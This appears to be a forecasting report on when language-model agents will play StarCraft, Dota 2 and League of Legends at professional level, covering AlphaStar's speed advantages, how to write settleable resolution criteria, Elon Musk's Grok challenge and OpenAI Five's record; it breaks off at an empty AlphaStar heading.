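# Forecasting when language-model agents will play complex real-time games at expert level

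## What counts as a complex real-time game, an expert and a language-model agent

StarCraft, Dota 2 and League of Legends are competitive video games in which all players act at the same time instead of taking turns, and all three have full-time professional players. In 2018 and 2019, two AI systems that were each built for a single game, OpenAI Five for Dota 2 and AlphaStar for StarCraft II, reached professional level. General language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are far below that level. In Swerdlow's *Brood War Bench* (September 2026), current models played StarCraft against one another, and none rose above beginner level. The forecasting problem is to say when general language models will reach professional level.

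Vinyals, Ewalds and colleagues (2017), who released a research interface to StarCraft II, explain in *StarCraft II* why such games are useful tests. Winning is an objective measure, the game's designers rather than the researchers set the difficulty, and researchers can compare results against many skilled humans. Such games are also useful for testing language models because most tests of their reasoning only require them to answer a question. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Scaling*, object that such tests treat reasoning as a single shot and leave out both the opponent and the time pressure. A StarCraft match requires fast decisions, long plans and learning about an opponent in one task with a clear winner.

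A win might not show that an agent can plan. *Thoughts on Esport AIs*, a 2018 blog post, distinguishes planning from following plans. A system that has trained on enough games might use superb control and a few dozen well-learned patterns to beat professionals, without working out anything new during the match. On this view, the planning happened during training. So it matters how an agent became good, as well as whether it wins.

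### How the games run

A standard StarCraft match has two players, who each start with a small base and a few workers that gather minerals and gas. Players spend these resources on more workers, on buildings that produce soldiers, and on research that unlocks better ones. Resources spent on workers bring a larger income later but a smaller army now, and much of the strategy lies in balancing the two. A player who loses every building loses the game. The three factions, called races (Terran, Protoss and Zerg), have different units and styles of play. Researchers work with both StarCraft: Brood War and its successor, StarCraft II.

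Players see only the parts of the map near their own units. The rest is hidden by what players call the fog of war, so they have to send a unit to see what the opponent is building. A match lasts from a few minutes to an hour. Games like this, in which players run an economy and an army at once, are called real-time strategy (RTS) games.

Dota 2 is a multiplayer online battle arena, or MOBA. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2021), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe a square map with two teams of five defending bases in opposite corners. Each player controls one hero with its own abilities. Streams of weak computer-controlled soldiers, called creeps, march constantly towards the enemy base. Killing them earns gold, which buys equipment for the hero. The game ends when one team destroys the central structure in the other's base, typically after about 45 minutes.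 Fog of war applies here too, though teammates share what they see. League of Legends has much the same design, but heroes are called champions and creeps are called minions.

A MOBA player works with four teammates but controls far fewer units than a StarCraft player, who may command hundreds.

### What makes them hard for a machine

One difficulty is the number of possible actions. A chess player has around 35 legal moves in a typical position, and a Go player has about 250. Berner and colleagues' Dota 2 system chose among 8,000 to 80,000 actions at each step, depending on the hero. Published figures for StarCraft II are larger, but they disagree. Vinyals and colleagues put the number at about 10^8 in their 2017 paper, while *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, the 2019 paper on AlphaStar, gives about 10^26. The 2017 figure counts point-and-click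 commands, whereas the 2019 figure counts orders that combine an action, any subset of the player's units, a target and the time of the agent's next observation. Such counts depend heavily on the interface, so they don't measure how difficult a game is.

The effects of a choice can also take a long time to appear. Dota 2 runs at 30 frames a second, so a 45-minute game has 81,000 frames, and a system that acts on every fourth frame makes about 20,000 decisions. A chess game usually lasts 80 moves. A StarCraft player who picks the wrong building in the second minute may not see the effect until the tenth, when the armies meet, and by then thousands of other decisions could equally be the cause.

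Opponents also adapt, and no single strategy beats all the others. An early attack works against a player who spent everything on workers but fails against one who prepared for it. A style that wins every practice game can start losing once an opponent has seen it twice.

Time pressure may be the worst of these problems for language models. *LOLPlay* (Yu, 2026) tested three models in live League of Legends matches that kept running while the model prepared its reply. GPT-6 Astra, a leading OpenAI model, took an average of 7.5 seconds to respond at its lowest reasoning setting and 16.7 seconds at its highest. StarCraft II updates 22.4 times a second at its fast speed, so a model with a 7.5-second delay would be acting on information 168 updates old, and the soldiers it was trying to command may well have died by then.

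Some tests remove this problem on purpose. *RTSGAMEBENCH* (Kim, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) uses the open RTS game Beyond All Reason and pauses it whenever the model is computing, to measure strategy separately from reaction speed. The design is sensible for that purpose, but a win under those conditions is no evidence that the same agent could keep up with a human.

### The ladder of human skill

Blizzard Entertainment, StarCraft's publisher, sorts ranked StarCraft II players into seven leagues: Bronze, Silver, Gold, Platinum, Diamond, Master and Grandmaster. The share of players in each league has changed over time, so "Gold level" can mean different things in different years. *Video Game Telemetry as a Critical Tool*, a 2013 study of 3,360 players, puts 20% of players in each of the lowest four leagues. A later forum post, *ranked ladder activity analysis*, lists newer Blizzard targets with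 a much smaller Bronze and a larger Gold, and estimates that Gold actually held 44% of active players. The sizes of the top leagues have been steadier. Swain (2011), in *New Master League for StarCaft II*, reported that Master was the top 2% of active players in each region and that Grandmaster was planned above it for roughly the best 200.

The game also comes with built-in computer opponents at ten difficulty levels. They follow hand-written rules, and the top three levels cheat by getting extra resources or seeing the hidden map. *LLMs Are Not Good Strategists, Yet Memory-Enhanced Agency Boosts Reasoning* (2026) places all ten levels on the human ladder, as the last column below shows.

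| League | Share of players, 2013 study | Later target share | Built-in AI levels at about this strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bronze | 20% | 8% | 1–3 (Very Easy to Medium) |
| Silver | 20% | 20% | 4–6 (Hard to Very Hard) |
| Gold | 20% | 32% | 7–9 (Elite and two cheating levels) |
| Platinum | 20% | 20% | 10 (Cheat Insane) |
| Diamond | 18% | 18% | none |
| Master | 2% | 2% | none |
| Grandmaster | about 200 players a region | about 200 players a region | none |

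These placements are approximate. *TStarBots* (2018) cites forum opinion that puts level 10 between Platinum and Diamond, slightly higher than the table does. The level names also vary between sources. "Hard" is level 4 in the table but level 5 in *Applying supervised and reinforcement learning methods to create neural-network-based agents* (2021), which calls level 4 "Medium-hard", so a claim that an agent "beat the Hard AI" could refer to either level. The same 2021 work estimates that a newcomer needs several hours of experience with RTS games to beat Medium.

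There is a rough way to check the middle of the table. Blizzard gives each player a Match Making Rating (MMR), similar to a chess rating, and the AlphaStar paper reports how a rating gap translates into a chance of winning:

P(win) ≈ Φ(gap / 568)

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts a distance from the average into a percentage. A lead of 100 points gives a 57% chance of winning, 568 points gives 84%, and 1,000 points gives 96%. An early Protoss version of AlphaStar, trained only to imitate humans, had a rating of 3,607 against people and won 96% of its games against the level 7 "Elite" opponent. The formula therefore puts Elite about 1,000 points lower, near 2,600. The top 22% of players began at 3,500, so placing Elite in the middle leagues or below seems about right. This estimate is crude because the formula describes matches between humans, and a scripted opponent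 that repeats itself can lose more often than its general strength suggests.

The main reason to discount wins over the built-in AI is that its strategies are narrow and, as Vinyals and colleagues warned in 2017, easy to exploit. According to *SC2 League Prediction*, early learning systems could only tie with the easiest level, but later ones found the built-in AI's weaknesses and now beat the hardest level consistently. Even the hardest level is far below a professional. Dario "TLO" Wünsch, a professional who advised the AlphaStar team, was rated about 6,336. A player rated 3,500 would be about 2,840 points below him, or five times 568, and would have practically no chance of winning.

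Better players also act faster. Speed is usually measured in actions per minute (APM), the number of commands a player gives each minute. Beginners often stay below 50. Vinyals and colleagues (2017) give a human range of 30 to 300, with professionals often spiking above 500, and Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II* puts professionals at more than 300. The human players in the AlphaStar paper's online games averaged between 234 and 317, depending on race. About 300 is therefore a fair round figure for a StarCraft professional, though the count includes many repeated clicks that change nothing. Swerdlow's best language-model system averaged 12.6. Raw speed matters less in Dota 2 because each player controls a single hero.

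In this report, "expert level" means winning a match series against top professionals under stated limits on speed and information. A Grandmaster rating is not enough. When AlphaStar earned one, Dave Churchill, a researcher who works on StarCraft programs, judged it "not yet even close to playing at a world champion level", according to an article that Scientific American reprinted from Nature. The limits matter because a program could otherwise win by acting faster than its opponent while making worse decisions. Some older StarCraft programs issued tens of thousands of actions a minute or viewed the whole map at once.

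### Agents and harnesses

A large language model is a neural network that developers train on huge amounts of text, and now also images, to predict what comes next. On its own, it takes in a prompt and returns a reply. A language-model agent is a program that runs such a model in a loop, so that the model repeatedly reads a situation, chooses an action and sees the result. In Yu's League of Legends test, the model receives a screenshot, an instruction (such as to reach level 4 within seven minutes) and a short history of its recent actions. It answers with mouse and keyboard actions, such as right-clicking the ground to walk there or pressing Q to cast a spell.

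The harness is the software around the model that gives it observations, sends its actions to the game and stores notes between calls. Some harnesses do much more. One built by Kim and colleagues lets the model sort its soldiers into groups and give each group a small branching plan. A group then moves on to its next order when a condition is met, without another call to the model. The harness also keeps a log of recent events and a running summary of the whole game.

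Latency, the time between an observation and the action based on it, is separate from APM. A model that replies every ten seconds can still produce a high APM if each reply contains many commands or if the harness expands one order into dozens. But it can't react within those ten seconds unless the harness reacts for it, and the more the harness does, the harder it is to say that the language model is playing. This difficulty is older than language models. In OpenAI Five, for example, hand-written scripts decided the order in which heroes bought their items.

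### Three routes to expert level

In direct play, a general language model chooses the moves during the game, with no training on that game beyond what was in its general training data. Swerdlow's and Yu's tests both use direct play. We would learn the most about general ability from success at direct play, which is also the approach that latency hurts most.

Game-specific training means training a model on the game before it plays. The model can learn from records of human matches, from its own games, or both. The main technique is self-play reinforcement learning, in which the model plays copies of itself and training makes it more likely to repeat choices that led to wins.

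A toy version of StarCraft with only three openings shows how this works. Attacking early beats investing in the economy, investing beats defending, and defending beats attacking. A win scores +1, a loss −1, and two identical openings score 0. Suppose the program invests 60% of the time and attacks or defends 20% each. Against a copy of itself, attacking scores 0.6 − 0.2 = +0.4 on average, investing scores 0, and defending scores −0.4. Training on these results therefore makes attacks more common, without anyone telling the program that attacking is a good idea.

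If attacks then rise to 60%, with the other two openings at 20% each, the same sum gives defending +0.4. The program therefore drifts towards defence and then back to investing, where it began. It can repeat this cycle forever without improving. The AlphaStar team ran into such cycles, and the standard remedy is to keep old versions and play against them as well. Pooling the toy program's three stages gives an opponent that picks each opening a third of the time. Every opening scores 0 against that opponent, so the program gains nothing by switching. OpenAI Five played its latest version in 80% of its training games and older versions in the other 20%.

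A real match involves thousands of choices, compared with one in the toy example, and it is hard to tell from the final result which of them mattered. Berner and colleagues therefore also rewarded their system for intermediate events such as collecting resources. Self-play at this scale takes an enormous number of games, and the cost of running them is the main obstacle to this approach. If the network being trained starts as a language model, it may also become so specialised that it can hardly be called a language model any more.

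In bot writing, the language model writes or trains a separate program, a bot, which plays the match without it. *StarSkirmish Bench v0.2* (McPheeters, 2026) gives each model one hour to write a Brood War bot in C++, starting from a skeleton that only gathers minerals. The model can compile its code, play practice games against other bots and read the logs. Whatever is in its folder when the hour ends goes into the tournament. The finished bot reacts at machine speed, so the model's slowness doesn't matter during play. The result depends on whether the model can write a good program and improve it by testing.

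Mixed cases are likely. Before or during a match, an agent might write a script to control its army while making the large decisions itself. Whether such a win should count depends on how the forecast question defines the player.

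## Stating a forecast that can be settled

Anyone who predicts that language models will "master StarCraft by 2028" can dispute almost any result afterwards. Resolution criteria, the written conditions that decide whether a forecast came true, prevent this, but careless criteria can cause a correct forecast to be judged wrong. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*, a column about prediction markets, describes people who predicted an event correctly but lost their bets on a technicality. Steptoe's *It's Not on the House*, a law firm's advice to the operators of such markets, recommends defining key terms before trading begins, because the losing side has an incentive to dispute vague ones.

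### The game, the rules and the opponents

"StarCraft" could mean Brood War or StarCraft II, and the publishers of League of Legends and Dota 2 regularly change the strength of heroes and items. A system that learned from last year's matches may have learned strengths that are now out of date, so a match on an old version can favour the machine. The simplest fix is for the forecast to require the version that professional tournaments are using in the week of the match.

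Developers have also restricted the choices available in a game. OpenAI Five played Dota 2 with 17 of its 117 heroes, which removed most of the combinations that a professional team has to prepare for. AlphaStar's first StarCraft II matches against professionals used only one race, Protoss, which one of the two opponents, TLO, did not normally play. A forecaster who means the full game should specify that every hero or race is available and that the humans play their usual one.

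The forecast also needs a test for "top professional". A placing in a named tournament within the past year is easy to check. Past fame is a poor test because players decline, and a retired champion may accept an exhibition match that a current one would refuse. A prize for the human players also helps, since a team that treats the match as publicity may not prepare.

### What AlphaStar showed about human speed

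AlphaStar beat TLO and another professional, Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, 5–0 each in December 2018. DeepMind, the Google-owned laboratory that built it, announced the results on 24 January 2019 and released recordings of the games. DeepMind said AlphaStar had played at speeds similar to a human's, but many people who watched the recordings thought it had won by giving commands faster and more precisely than any person could.

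Korzekwa (2019) investigated this complaint in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, written for AI Impacts, a research group that studies the pace of AI progress. On the usual measure, actions per minute (APM), DeepMind seemed to be right. In the second game against MaNa, AlphaStar averaged 180 APM and MaNa averaged 270. MaNa was also faster when comparing each player's fastest five seconds, at 615 APM to AlphaStar's 495.

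MaNa's fastest moments came early in the game, when little was happening. He was switching back and forth between his workers and the building that produces them, without giving any new orders. AlphaStar's peak came in the battle that probably decided the game, and every command had a purpose. It was moving soldiers individually, concentrating fire on the weakest enemies and lifting others off the ground with a special ability.

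Korzekwa therefore compared speed in combat. The human sample came from 15 recordings of tournament games and included players whom StarCraft fans had named as exceptionally fast. For each one, Korzekwa noted the highest five-second peaks and judged by eye whether the player was mostly fighting at the time.

| Measure (APM) | Professionals | AlphaStar against MaNa |
|---|---|---|
| Average over the second game | 270 (MaNa) | 180 |
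| Fastest five seconds of the second game | 615 (MaNa) | 495 |
| Typical five-second peak in combat | 200–350 | above 400 on 14 occasions |
| Lowest combat peak found in a winning game | 215 | just under 500 |

Some humans went above 350 in combat, but those bursts included repeated clicks or orders to train new units, which a player can issue by holding down a key. Korzekwa could not confidently say that any human had exceeded 400 to 450 with useful combat commands alone. AlphaStar averaged more than 500 for over five seconds on six occasions, and it never misclicked. Korzekwa concluded that its speed advantage was large enough to substantially influence the match and was probably why it won.

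The method was rough because Korzekwa was not an expert player and the software sometimes misplaced events by a few seconds, a large error when each measurement covers only five seconds. But choosing unusually fast humans should have made AlphaStar look slower, so the choice of players can't explain the result. The analysis is strong evidence that AlphaStar was faster where it mattered, but much weaker evidence about who would have won at equal speed, since nobody replayed the games that way.

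A forecast question should limit bursts as well as averages. If the only rule were a maximum of 300 commands in any minute, a program could play at 100 APM for 50 seconds, using about 83 commands, and then issue the remaining 217 in a ten-second battle. It would be within the rule while playing that battle at 1,300 APM, more than twice the rate of MaNa's fastest burst.

The forecast needs a limit on precision as well as on actions per minute. A human has to move a pointer across the screen and can miss. AlphaStar specified the unit and the coordinates directly, so it could command two soldiers at opposite edges of a battle without moving a pointer between them. It would keep that advantage even if its actions per minute were capped at a level taken from human records.

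### What the player can see

AlphaStar had a second advantage in how it saw the map. A human sees about one screen of the map at a time and has to move the camera to look elsewhere. In its ten winning games, AlphaStar received a list of all the visible units on the whole map, with their positions and damage. The fog of war still applied, but AlphaStar didn't have to use commands to look around. Korzekwa thought this helped it fight in several places at once, which it did to great effect against MaNa.

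For a live match in January 2019, DeepMind trained a version that had to move a camera, and MaNa beat it. This version had also trained for only half as long as the agents that beat MaNa in December, and agents with about that much training had lost 94% of their games against the December ones. MaNa also found a blunder that the program kept repeating. Korzekwa suspected that the camera and the shorter training mattered most, but one game could not separate their effects or show that the December agents' wider view had been decisive.

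DeepMind responded to its critics by changing the conditions. In July 2019 it began entering AlphaStar anonymously in ranked games on the European server. This version had to use a camera, and DeepMind said it had consulted professionals about limits on actions per minute (APM) and per second. Korzekwa looked at recordings that players had posted because they suspected their opponent was AlphaStar. In those games, its peaks reached only 380 APM and came outside combat.

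The 2019 AlphaStar paper gives the final limit as 22 non-duplicate actions in any five seconds, or 264 a minute. This is within Korzekwa's range for humans in combat. However, one AlphaStar action could select a group of soldiers, choose an order and pick a target, while a human may need a key press and two clicks to do the same. Resolution criteria that limit the number of actions therefore have to define what counts as one action.

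A camera restriction also doesn't specify whether the program works from pixels. Even with its camera restricted, AlphaStar received a list of objects rather than a picture. Current language models playing from screenshots would need the separate skill of recognising objects in an image, such as a half-hidden soldier in a crowded battle. In 2016, AI Impacts asked a survey question about a StarCraft program that sees only video of the screen, so AlphaStar's wins did not settle that question.

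Minimum reaction times currently matter much less for language models, which take seconds to reply, than for a harness that dodges attacks or aims spells by itself. The limit should therefore apply to the whole system, measured from when something appears on the screen to when the first related command reaches the game.

### How many games are enough

If two players are equal and each game is independent, the chance that one named player wins all n games of a series is 0.5^n, which is 25% for two games and 3.1% for five. In a ten-game series, the named player wins at least nine games in 11 of the 1,024 possible sequences of results (one with no losses and ten with a single loss), a chance of 1.1%.

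The same calculation works for a side that really is stronger.

| Result for the named side | Wins 50% of games | Wins 60% | Wins 70% | Wins 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2–0 | 25% | 36% | 49% | 81% |
| 5–0 | 3.1% | 7.8% | 17% | 59% |
| At least 9 of 10 | 1.1% | 4.6% | 15% | 74% |

A 2–0 win is weak evidence of superiority, since an equally matched side would win 2–0 a quarter of the time. A 5–0 win makes equality unlikely, but it doesn't establish dominance, because a side that wins 60% of its games will win 5–0 about once in 13 matches. A 5–0 win has less than a 5% chance only if the side's true win rate is below 55%.

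Requiring nine wins out of ten can also reject an expert agent. An agent that beats the world's best team 70% of the time is plainly at expert level, yet it would fail this test 85% of the time. A best-of-seven series, won by the first side to take four games, is easier to pass. The 70% agent would win it 87% of the time, and an agent equal to the team would win it half the time. Since an agent equal to top professionals is arguably at expert level, the series seems the better format. A forecaster who wants proof that the agent is superior would need a separate test.

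These figures assume that the public sees every attempt. DeepMind played its December 2018 games in private and announced them a month later. A company that can do this could also keep quiet about a loss. If an agent evenly matched with its opponents plays ten private five-game series, the chance that it wins at least one of them 5–0 is 27%. The criteria should count only matches that the organiser announced beforehand, and should limit the number of attempts.

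### Weaknesses that take many games to find

Games against a program are not independent, because people learn from earlier games. A human champion has developed habits over years of playing opponents who tried to exploit them, but a new program may have a serious flaw that no opponent has looked for yet.

A short match mostly measures an agent's strength against people who don't yet know its weaknesses. Suppose an agent has one flaw that would let a professional beat it at will, and that the professional has a 5% chance of discovering it in each game. The flaw would remain undiscovered through five games 77% of the time, through ten games 60% of the time, and through 100 games only 0.6% of the time. The 5% is invented, but the same pattern holds for any rare flaw.

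AlphaStar's professional opponents had even less chance to learn how it played than the number of games suggests. Korzekwa notes that TLO and MaNa faced a different agent in each of their 11 games. Each agent favoured its own mix of soldiers, so what MaNa learned about one might not have applied to the next. When AlphaStar later played on the European server, people posted games in which it trapped its own army behind its buildings, crowded its soldiers into a dangerous bottleneck or stuck to a failing plan. It still won most of its games. A program can be very good on average and still have weaknesses that a prepared opponent would exploit every time.

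OpenAI set a more demanding test by letting the public play OpenAI Five. According to Sheep Esports' *Grok 5 wants to face the best LoL team* (2025), OpenAI Five won more than 99% of these games against thousands of people. Flaws have many chances to appear over thousands of games, but most of the players were not professionals, and an amateur may find a weakness without being good enough to exploit it.

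So the humans should be able to practise against the system they will face, and the developer should not be able to change it afterwards. With the same invented 5% chance per game, 20 practice games would reveal the flaw 64% of the time, and 50 games would reveal it 92% of the time. Fifty League of Legends games take roughly 25 hours, which a professional team could fit into two weeks. Practice would also partly offset the developer's advantage of being able to study hundreds of recorded games by any well-known team.

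Giving the human players 50 practice games against the agent makes a "Yes" harder to reach. The games make up for the agent's lack of the long public record that a human finalist would have. Some forecasters will still think the practice unfair to the machine, because human finalists don't usually give their opponents 50 games to study them.

### When is the language model playing?

The forecast question should state whether a language model combined with a conventional game-playing network counts. Otherwise, a company could let the language model choose the opening, leave the rest to the network, and announce that a language model had beaten the world champions.

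One possible test is whether the general language model or the harness chooses the moves. In direct play, the model should decide where each hero goes, whom it attacks and when it uses its abilities, while the harness only translates those decisions into clicks. This test is strict but fairly easy to check from the harness's code. It is harder to apply when the model gives a standing order such as "retreat if health falls below 30%" and the harness carries it out 40 seconds later, because the model chose the rule but the code determined when the hero retreated.

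A replacement test could help show whether an agent's skill comes from its language model or its harness. A referee swaps in a much weaker language model, leaves the harness unchanged and has the modified agent play ranked games. If it still beats strong amateurs, the harness is supplying much of the skill. The test isn't perfect, since a good harness might need a good model to work at all, but it would detect a chatbot attached to a conventional game-playing network.

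The criteria should limit how much game-specific training may change the model. They can require the version that plays to still answer ordinary questions and to keep, say, 90% of its original score on general tests named in advance. Any such threshold is arbitrary, but choosing one before the match is better than arguing about it afterwards.

Bot writing deserves a separate question. Writing a program that defeats a champion shows remarkable programming ability, but the model itself didn't play in real time. A forecaster may reasonably give the three routes very different probabilities, and the answer to a single question that accepts all of them will mostly depend on whichever is easiest.

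### Elon Musk's challenge to the League of Legends champions

On 25 November 2025, Elon Musk proposed that Grok 5, the next language model from his company xAI, try to beat the best human League of Legends team in 2026. Gogoi reports Musk's two conditions in *Elon Musk Challenges Pro League of Legends Team To Battle Grok AI*. The model could see the monitor only through a camera, with vision no better than 20/20, and it would have "reaction latency and click rate no faster than human". Musk added that xAI had designed Grok 5 to play any game "just by reading the instructions and experimenting".

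Musk didn't name a team, but fans assumed he meant T1, a South Korean team that had won three World Championships in a row. T1 replied "we are ready, R U?" with an animated image of its star player, Lee "Faker" Sang-hyeok, according to PCGamesN's *Elon Musk wants Grok AI to challenge League of Legends' best esports*. Marc Merrill, co-founder of the game's publisher, Riot Games, answered "let's discuss". Former professionals were doubtful, and Joedat "Voyboy" Esfahani called it "definitely not possible by 2026". Oriol Vinyals, who led the work on AlphaStar, suggested that Grok play StarCraft instead, using a mouse and keyboard.

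A year later, Grok 5 had still not come out. 凤凰网's *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026), a column on a Chinese news site, reports that xAI had planned to release it in the first quarter of 2026 but was still testing several versions of the earlier Grok 4.8 on 7 December. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival* (2026) reports that Musk admitted on 10 November that Grok 4.8 was not as good as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, and predicted that Grok 5 could overtake Opus 5.5 within months. He estimated two or three months, which would run into early 2027. There was no sign that a match had been arranged, so the challenge will almost certainly lapse at the end of the year.

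T1 is no longer the obvious opponent either. *Se cortó la racha de Faker* (Gaete, 2026) reported that T1 had lost its World Championship semi-final 3–1 to the Chinese team BLG, which went on to face Gen.G in the final on 14 November. The challenge was worded as Grok against the best human team, which would now be a different one, but most people remember it as Grok against T1.

Traders on the prediction market Polymarket faced this kind of gap. Struct's *Will T1 beat Grok AI in 2026* reproduces the rules of a market that pays "Yes" if Grok officially defeats T1 in any exhibition or competitive match during the year. The title reverses the two sides. The rules don't mention Grok 5, a camera or a speed limit, so the market could pay "Yes" for a win by an older Grok that read the game's data directly and reacted at machine speed. It would still resolve to "No" if Grok 5 met all of Musk's conditions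 but beat the new world champions instead of T1. It also resolves to "No" if no match takes place, so even a very low price would reveal little about whether Grok can play.

Musk's own terms are vague in more important ways:

- "No faster than human" could refer to an average person, a typical professional or the fastest player alive. Sheep Esports reported it as average human capability, which is not in Musk's wording. It could also apply to each second, each minute or the whole game.
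- A camera with 20/20 sharpness barely limits what the model sees. A person with that eyesight, sitting 60 centimetres from a screen, can make out details of about 0.17 millimetres, and the dots on a common 24-inch monitor are about 0.28 millimetres wide. Human vision is this sharp only in a patch about 2 centimetres across at that distance. A camera that is sharp across the whole screen can watch the battle and the small overview map at once, which is a minor version of AlphaStar's advantage.
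- "Experimenting" could mean ten games or ten million. Without a limit, it covers ordinary self-play reinforcement learning. Sheep Esports also took Musk to mean that Grok 5 would have no game-specific training, and Ngo (2025), in *Elon Musk challenges top League of Legends team to face AI Grok*, mentions a ban on using the game's code or data feeds, which Ngo attributes to another outlet.
- One model could control all five champions and combine what it sees on five screens, while the humans have to talk to each other.
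- Musk didn't give the number of games, the version, the choice of champions or any rule about practice. It is also unclear how Grok would press the buttons. According to Supercar Blondie's *Grok 5 is set to play League of Legends*, Musk floated the idea of robots using a mouse and keyboard.

### The challenge as full resolution criteria

The version below keeps Musk's idea of a general model that learns the game and plays with human senses and speed. It accepts any developer's model and any top team, because the broader question is when language models will reach this level. A forecaster could reasonably choose different numbers.

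1. The answer is "Yes" if a language-model agent wins a best-of-seven League of Legends series against an eligible team before the deadline. In every other case, including when nobody arranges a match, the answer is "No".
2. An eligible team reached the semi-finals of the most recent World Championship and fields at least four of the five players who did so. The organiser pays it a prize of at least $100,000 for winning.
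3. Both sides play the version used in top professional tournaments that week, under normal tournament rules for choosing champions, with the full set available.
4. The organiser announces the series and publishes its rules at least 14 days beforehand. Each developer gets two attempts in a calendar year, and a cancelled series counts as an attempt if the developer withdrew.
5. Five separate copies of the agent each control one champion. Each copy receives only the picture and sound that a human in its seat would get, at a resolution of no more than 1920 by 1080. The copies may send each other up to 150 words a minute, about the speed of speech.
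6. Each copy uses a mouse and keyboard, either real or simulated, and the pointer has to travel across the screen at a speed that professionals reach. Every key press and click counts as an action. A referee measures how many actions professionals in the same position make during fights in ten recent tournament games. In any one-second or five-second period, the agent may not exceed the rate that those players stay below 95% of the time.
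7. At least 200 milliseconds pass between an event on the screen and the system's first response to it. The referee checks this from recordings and input logs, including for actions that the harness starts by itself.
8. The developer freezes the model, the instructions and the harness two weeks before the series, and offers the team 50 practice games against them. During the series, the agent may keep written notes, but nobody may retrain it or edit its software.
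9. A general language model chooses the champions' movements, targets and abilities. The harness contains no network trained on League of Legends and no hand-written tactics. The model has practised at most 1,000 games, and its developer has not trained it specifically on League of Legends.
10. The result comes from Riot Games or the tournament organiser. If the two sides dispute a condition, three referees named in the announcement decide by majority.

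These criteria describe direct play. For game-specific training, a forecaster would replace condition 9 with a requirement that the trained model keep 90% of its score on general tests. For bot writing, the program would play, and the criteria would require that a language model wrote or trained it without human edits.

A forecast for StarCraft II needs only a few changes. The opponents could be three quarterfinalists from the latest world championship. Each would play their usual race in a best-of-seven series against the agent, which would have to win two of the three series. Because a StarCraft player can do useful things all over the map, the agent would also have to move the game's camera, and each camera movement would count as an action.

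When the criteria are strict, the forecast depends heavily on whether anyone stages a qualifying match. The chance of a "Yes" is the chance that such a match takes place multiplied by the chance that the agent wins it. If a forecaster thinks a match has a 20% chance of taking place and the agent would have a 30% chance of winning it, the right forecast is 6%. Someone who read that 6% as an estimate of ability would underestimate the agent's chance of winning by a factor of five. The remedy is to ask a second question with the same criteria that is cancelled if no match takes place, for which the forecast would be 30%.

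## How quickly AI reached professional level in Dota 2 and StarCraft II

The closest precedents for an expert language-model agent are three systems that have beaten professionals: OpenAI Five in Dota 2, AlphaStar in StarCraft II, and Tencent's system for Honor of Kings, a mobile game much like League of Legends. Each learned a single game, so they are good evidence about game-specific training but weak evidence about direct play.

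### OpenAI Five

OpenAI started with a simplified, one-on-one version of Dota 2. In August 2017, its bot for this version beat the professional Danil "Dendi" Ishutin on stage at The International, the game's annual world championship. OpenAI (2019) wrote that it had known clever strategies could exploit this bot.

By June 2018, OpenAI had a system for the team game, with five heroes on each side. Over the next ten months it met stronger opponents under rules that moved closer to the normal game. Berner and colleagues list the main matches:

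| Date | Opponent | Games won–lost | Special rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 June 2018 | Internal and audience teams | 4–0 | Same heroes on both sides, several couriers, no invisibility |
| 5 August 2018 | Five strong players | 2–1 | Several couriers, audience chose the heroes in game three |
| 9 August 2018 | Team Secret | 1–2 | Several couriers |
| 22–23 August 2018 | paiN Gaming and Chinese Legends | 0–2 | Heroes fixed in advance |
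| 5 October 2018 | Team Lithium | 3–0 | Heroes fixed in advance in two games |
| 16 January 2019 | SG Esports | 4–0 | Heroes fixed in advance in one game, same heroes on both sides in two |
| 1 February 2019 | Alliance | 3–0 | Unusual method of choosing heroes in one game |
| 13 April 2019 | OG | 2–0 | None beyond the general limits |

A courier is a creature that carries items from the shop to the heroes, and a team normally shared one. The opponents on 5 August were in the top 0.05% of Dota players, according to OpenAI, and four had played professionally. They won only the third game, in which the audience had deliberately chosen bad heroes for OpenAI Five.

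The first win over a professional team was a single game against Team Secret that lasted 17 minutes. The four losses to professional-level teams that month lasted between 39 and 53 minutes. These lengths fit Berner and colleagues' description of how the system played early in its training. It prioritized large fights over gathering resources, so it could win in under 20 minutes if it got ahead, but it had no way to recover once it fell behind.

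OpenAI kept the same basic method after these losses and trained the system for longer. The version that played OG, the reigning world champions, won 99.9% of its games against the version that had lost in August. That figure overstates the improvement, because the games used a release of Dota that the older version had never trained on. But the system's results against humans also improved, and it won all 12 games listed from October onwards.

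Even the OG match used only 17 heroes and left out items that let one player control several units at once. OpenAI had spent several weeks training with up to 25 heroes. The system's play with the added heroes reached roughly the level of the top 5% of players, but it wasn't improving fast enough to be ready for the match.

From 18 to 21 April 2019, OpenAI let the public play against its Dota 2 system. The system won 7,215 of 7,257 games, and 29 of the 3,193 human teams beat it. Berner and colleagues counted a game as a win if the humans abandoned it, which happened 3,140 times, sometimes before the fighting had started. Excluding those games lowers the win rate only from 99.4% to 99.0%.

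### What OpenAI Five learned from playing itself

OpenAI Five learned by playing against copies of itself, without records of human games. A system that learns this way can settle on a strategy that beats its copies and miss a better one. At one stage, its heroes tended to travel as a group of five along one of the map's three main paths. They won fights but gave up the gold on the other two paths.

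Another problem was Roshan, a powerful monster that rewards the team that kills it. Heroes attacked it early in training and died, and by the time they were strong enough to win, they had learned to avoid it. The researchers gave Roshan a random amount of health in each training game, sometimes almost none, so that weak heroes would occasionally kill it and discover the reward.

The researchers also had to decide how to divide rewards among the heroes on a team. At first the system learned fastest when each hero received rewards only for its own achievements. As it improved, mixing individual and shared rewards worked better, and eventually the team shared all rewards equally.

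The finished system played like humans in many ways, but it moved heroes around the map more often. It also attacked with badly wounded heroes when a human would usually be cautious, and it readily used powerful abilities that humans tend to save.

The training run behind these results lasted almost ten months, from 30 June 2018 to 22 April 2019, but much of that time went on adapting to new versions of Dota 2 from its publisher, Valve, and on features OpenAI kept adding to the system. Berner and colleagues developed a method called surgery, which altered the neural network without erasing its skills, and used it more than 20 times. After the OG match, they trained a new system from scratch using the final versions of the game and the system design. This took two months and about a fifth of the original run's computation, and the new system won more than 98% of its games against the old one.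 A second laboratory with the finished design might have needed far less time than OpenAI did.

### AlphaStar

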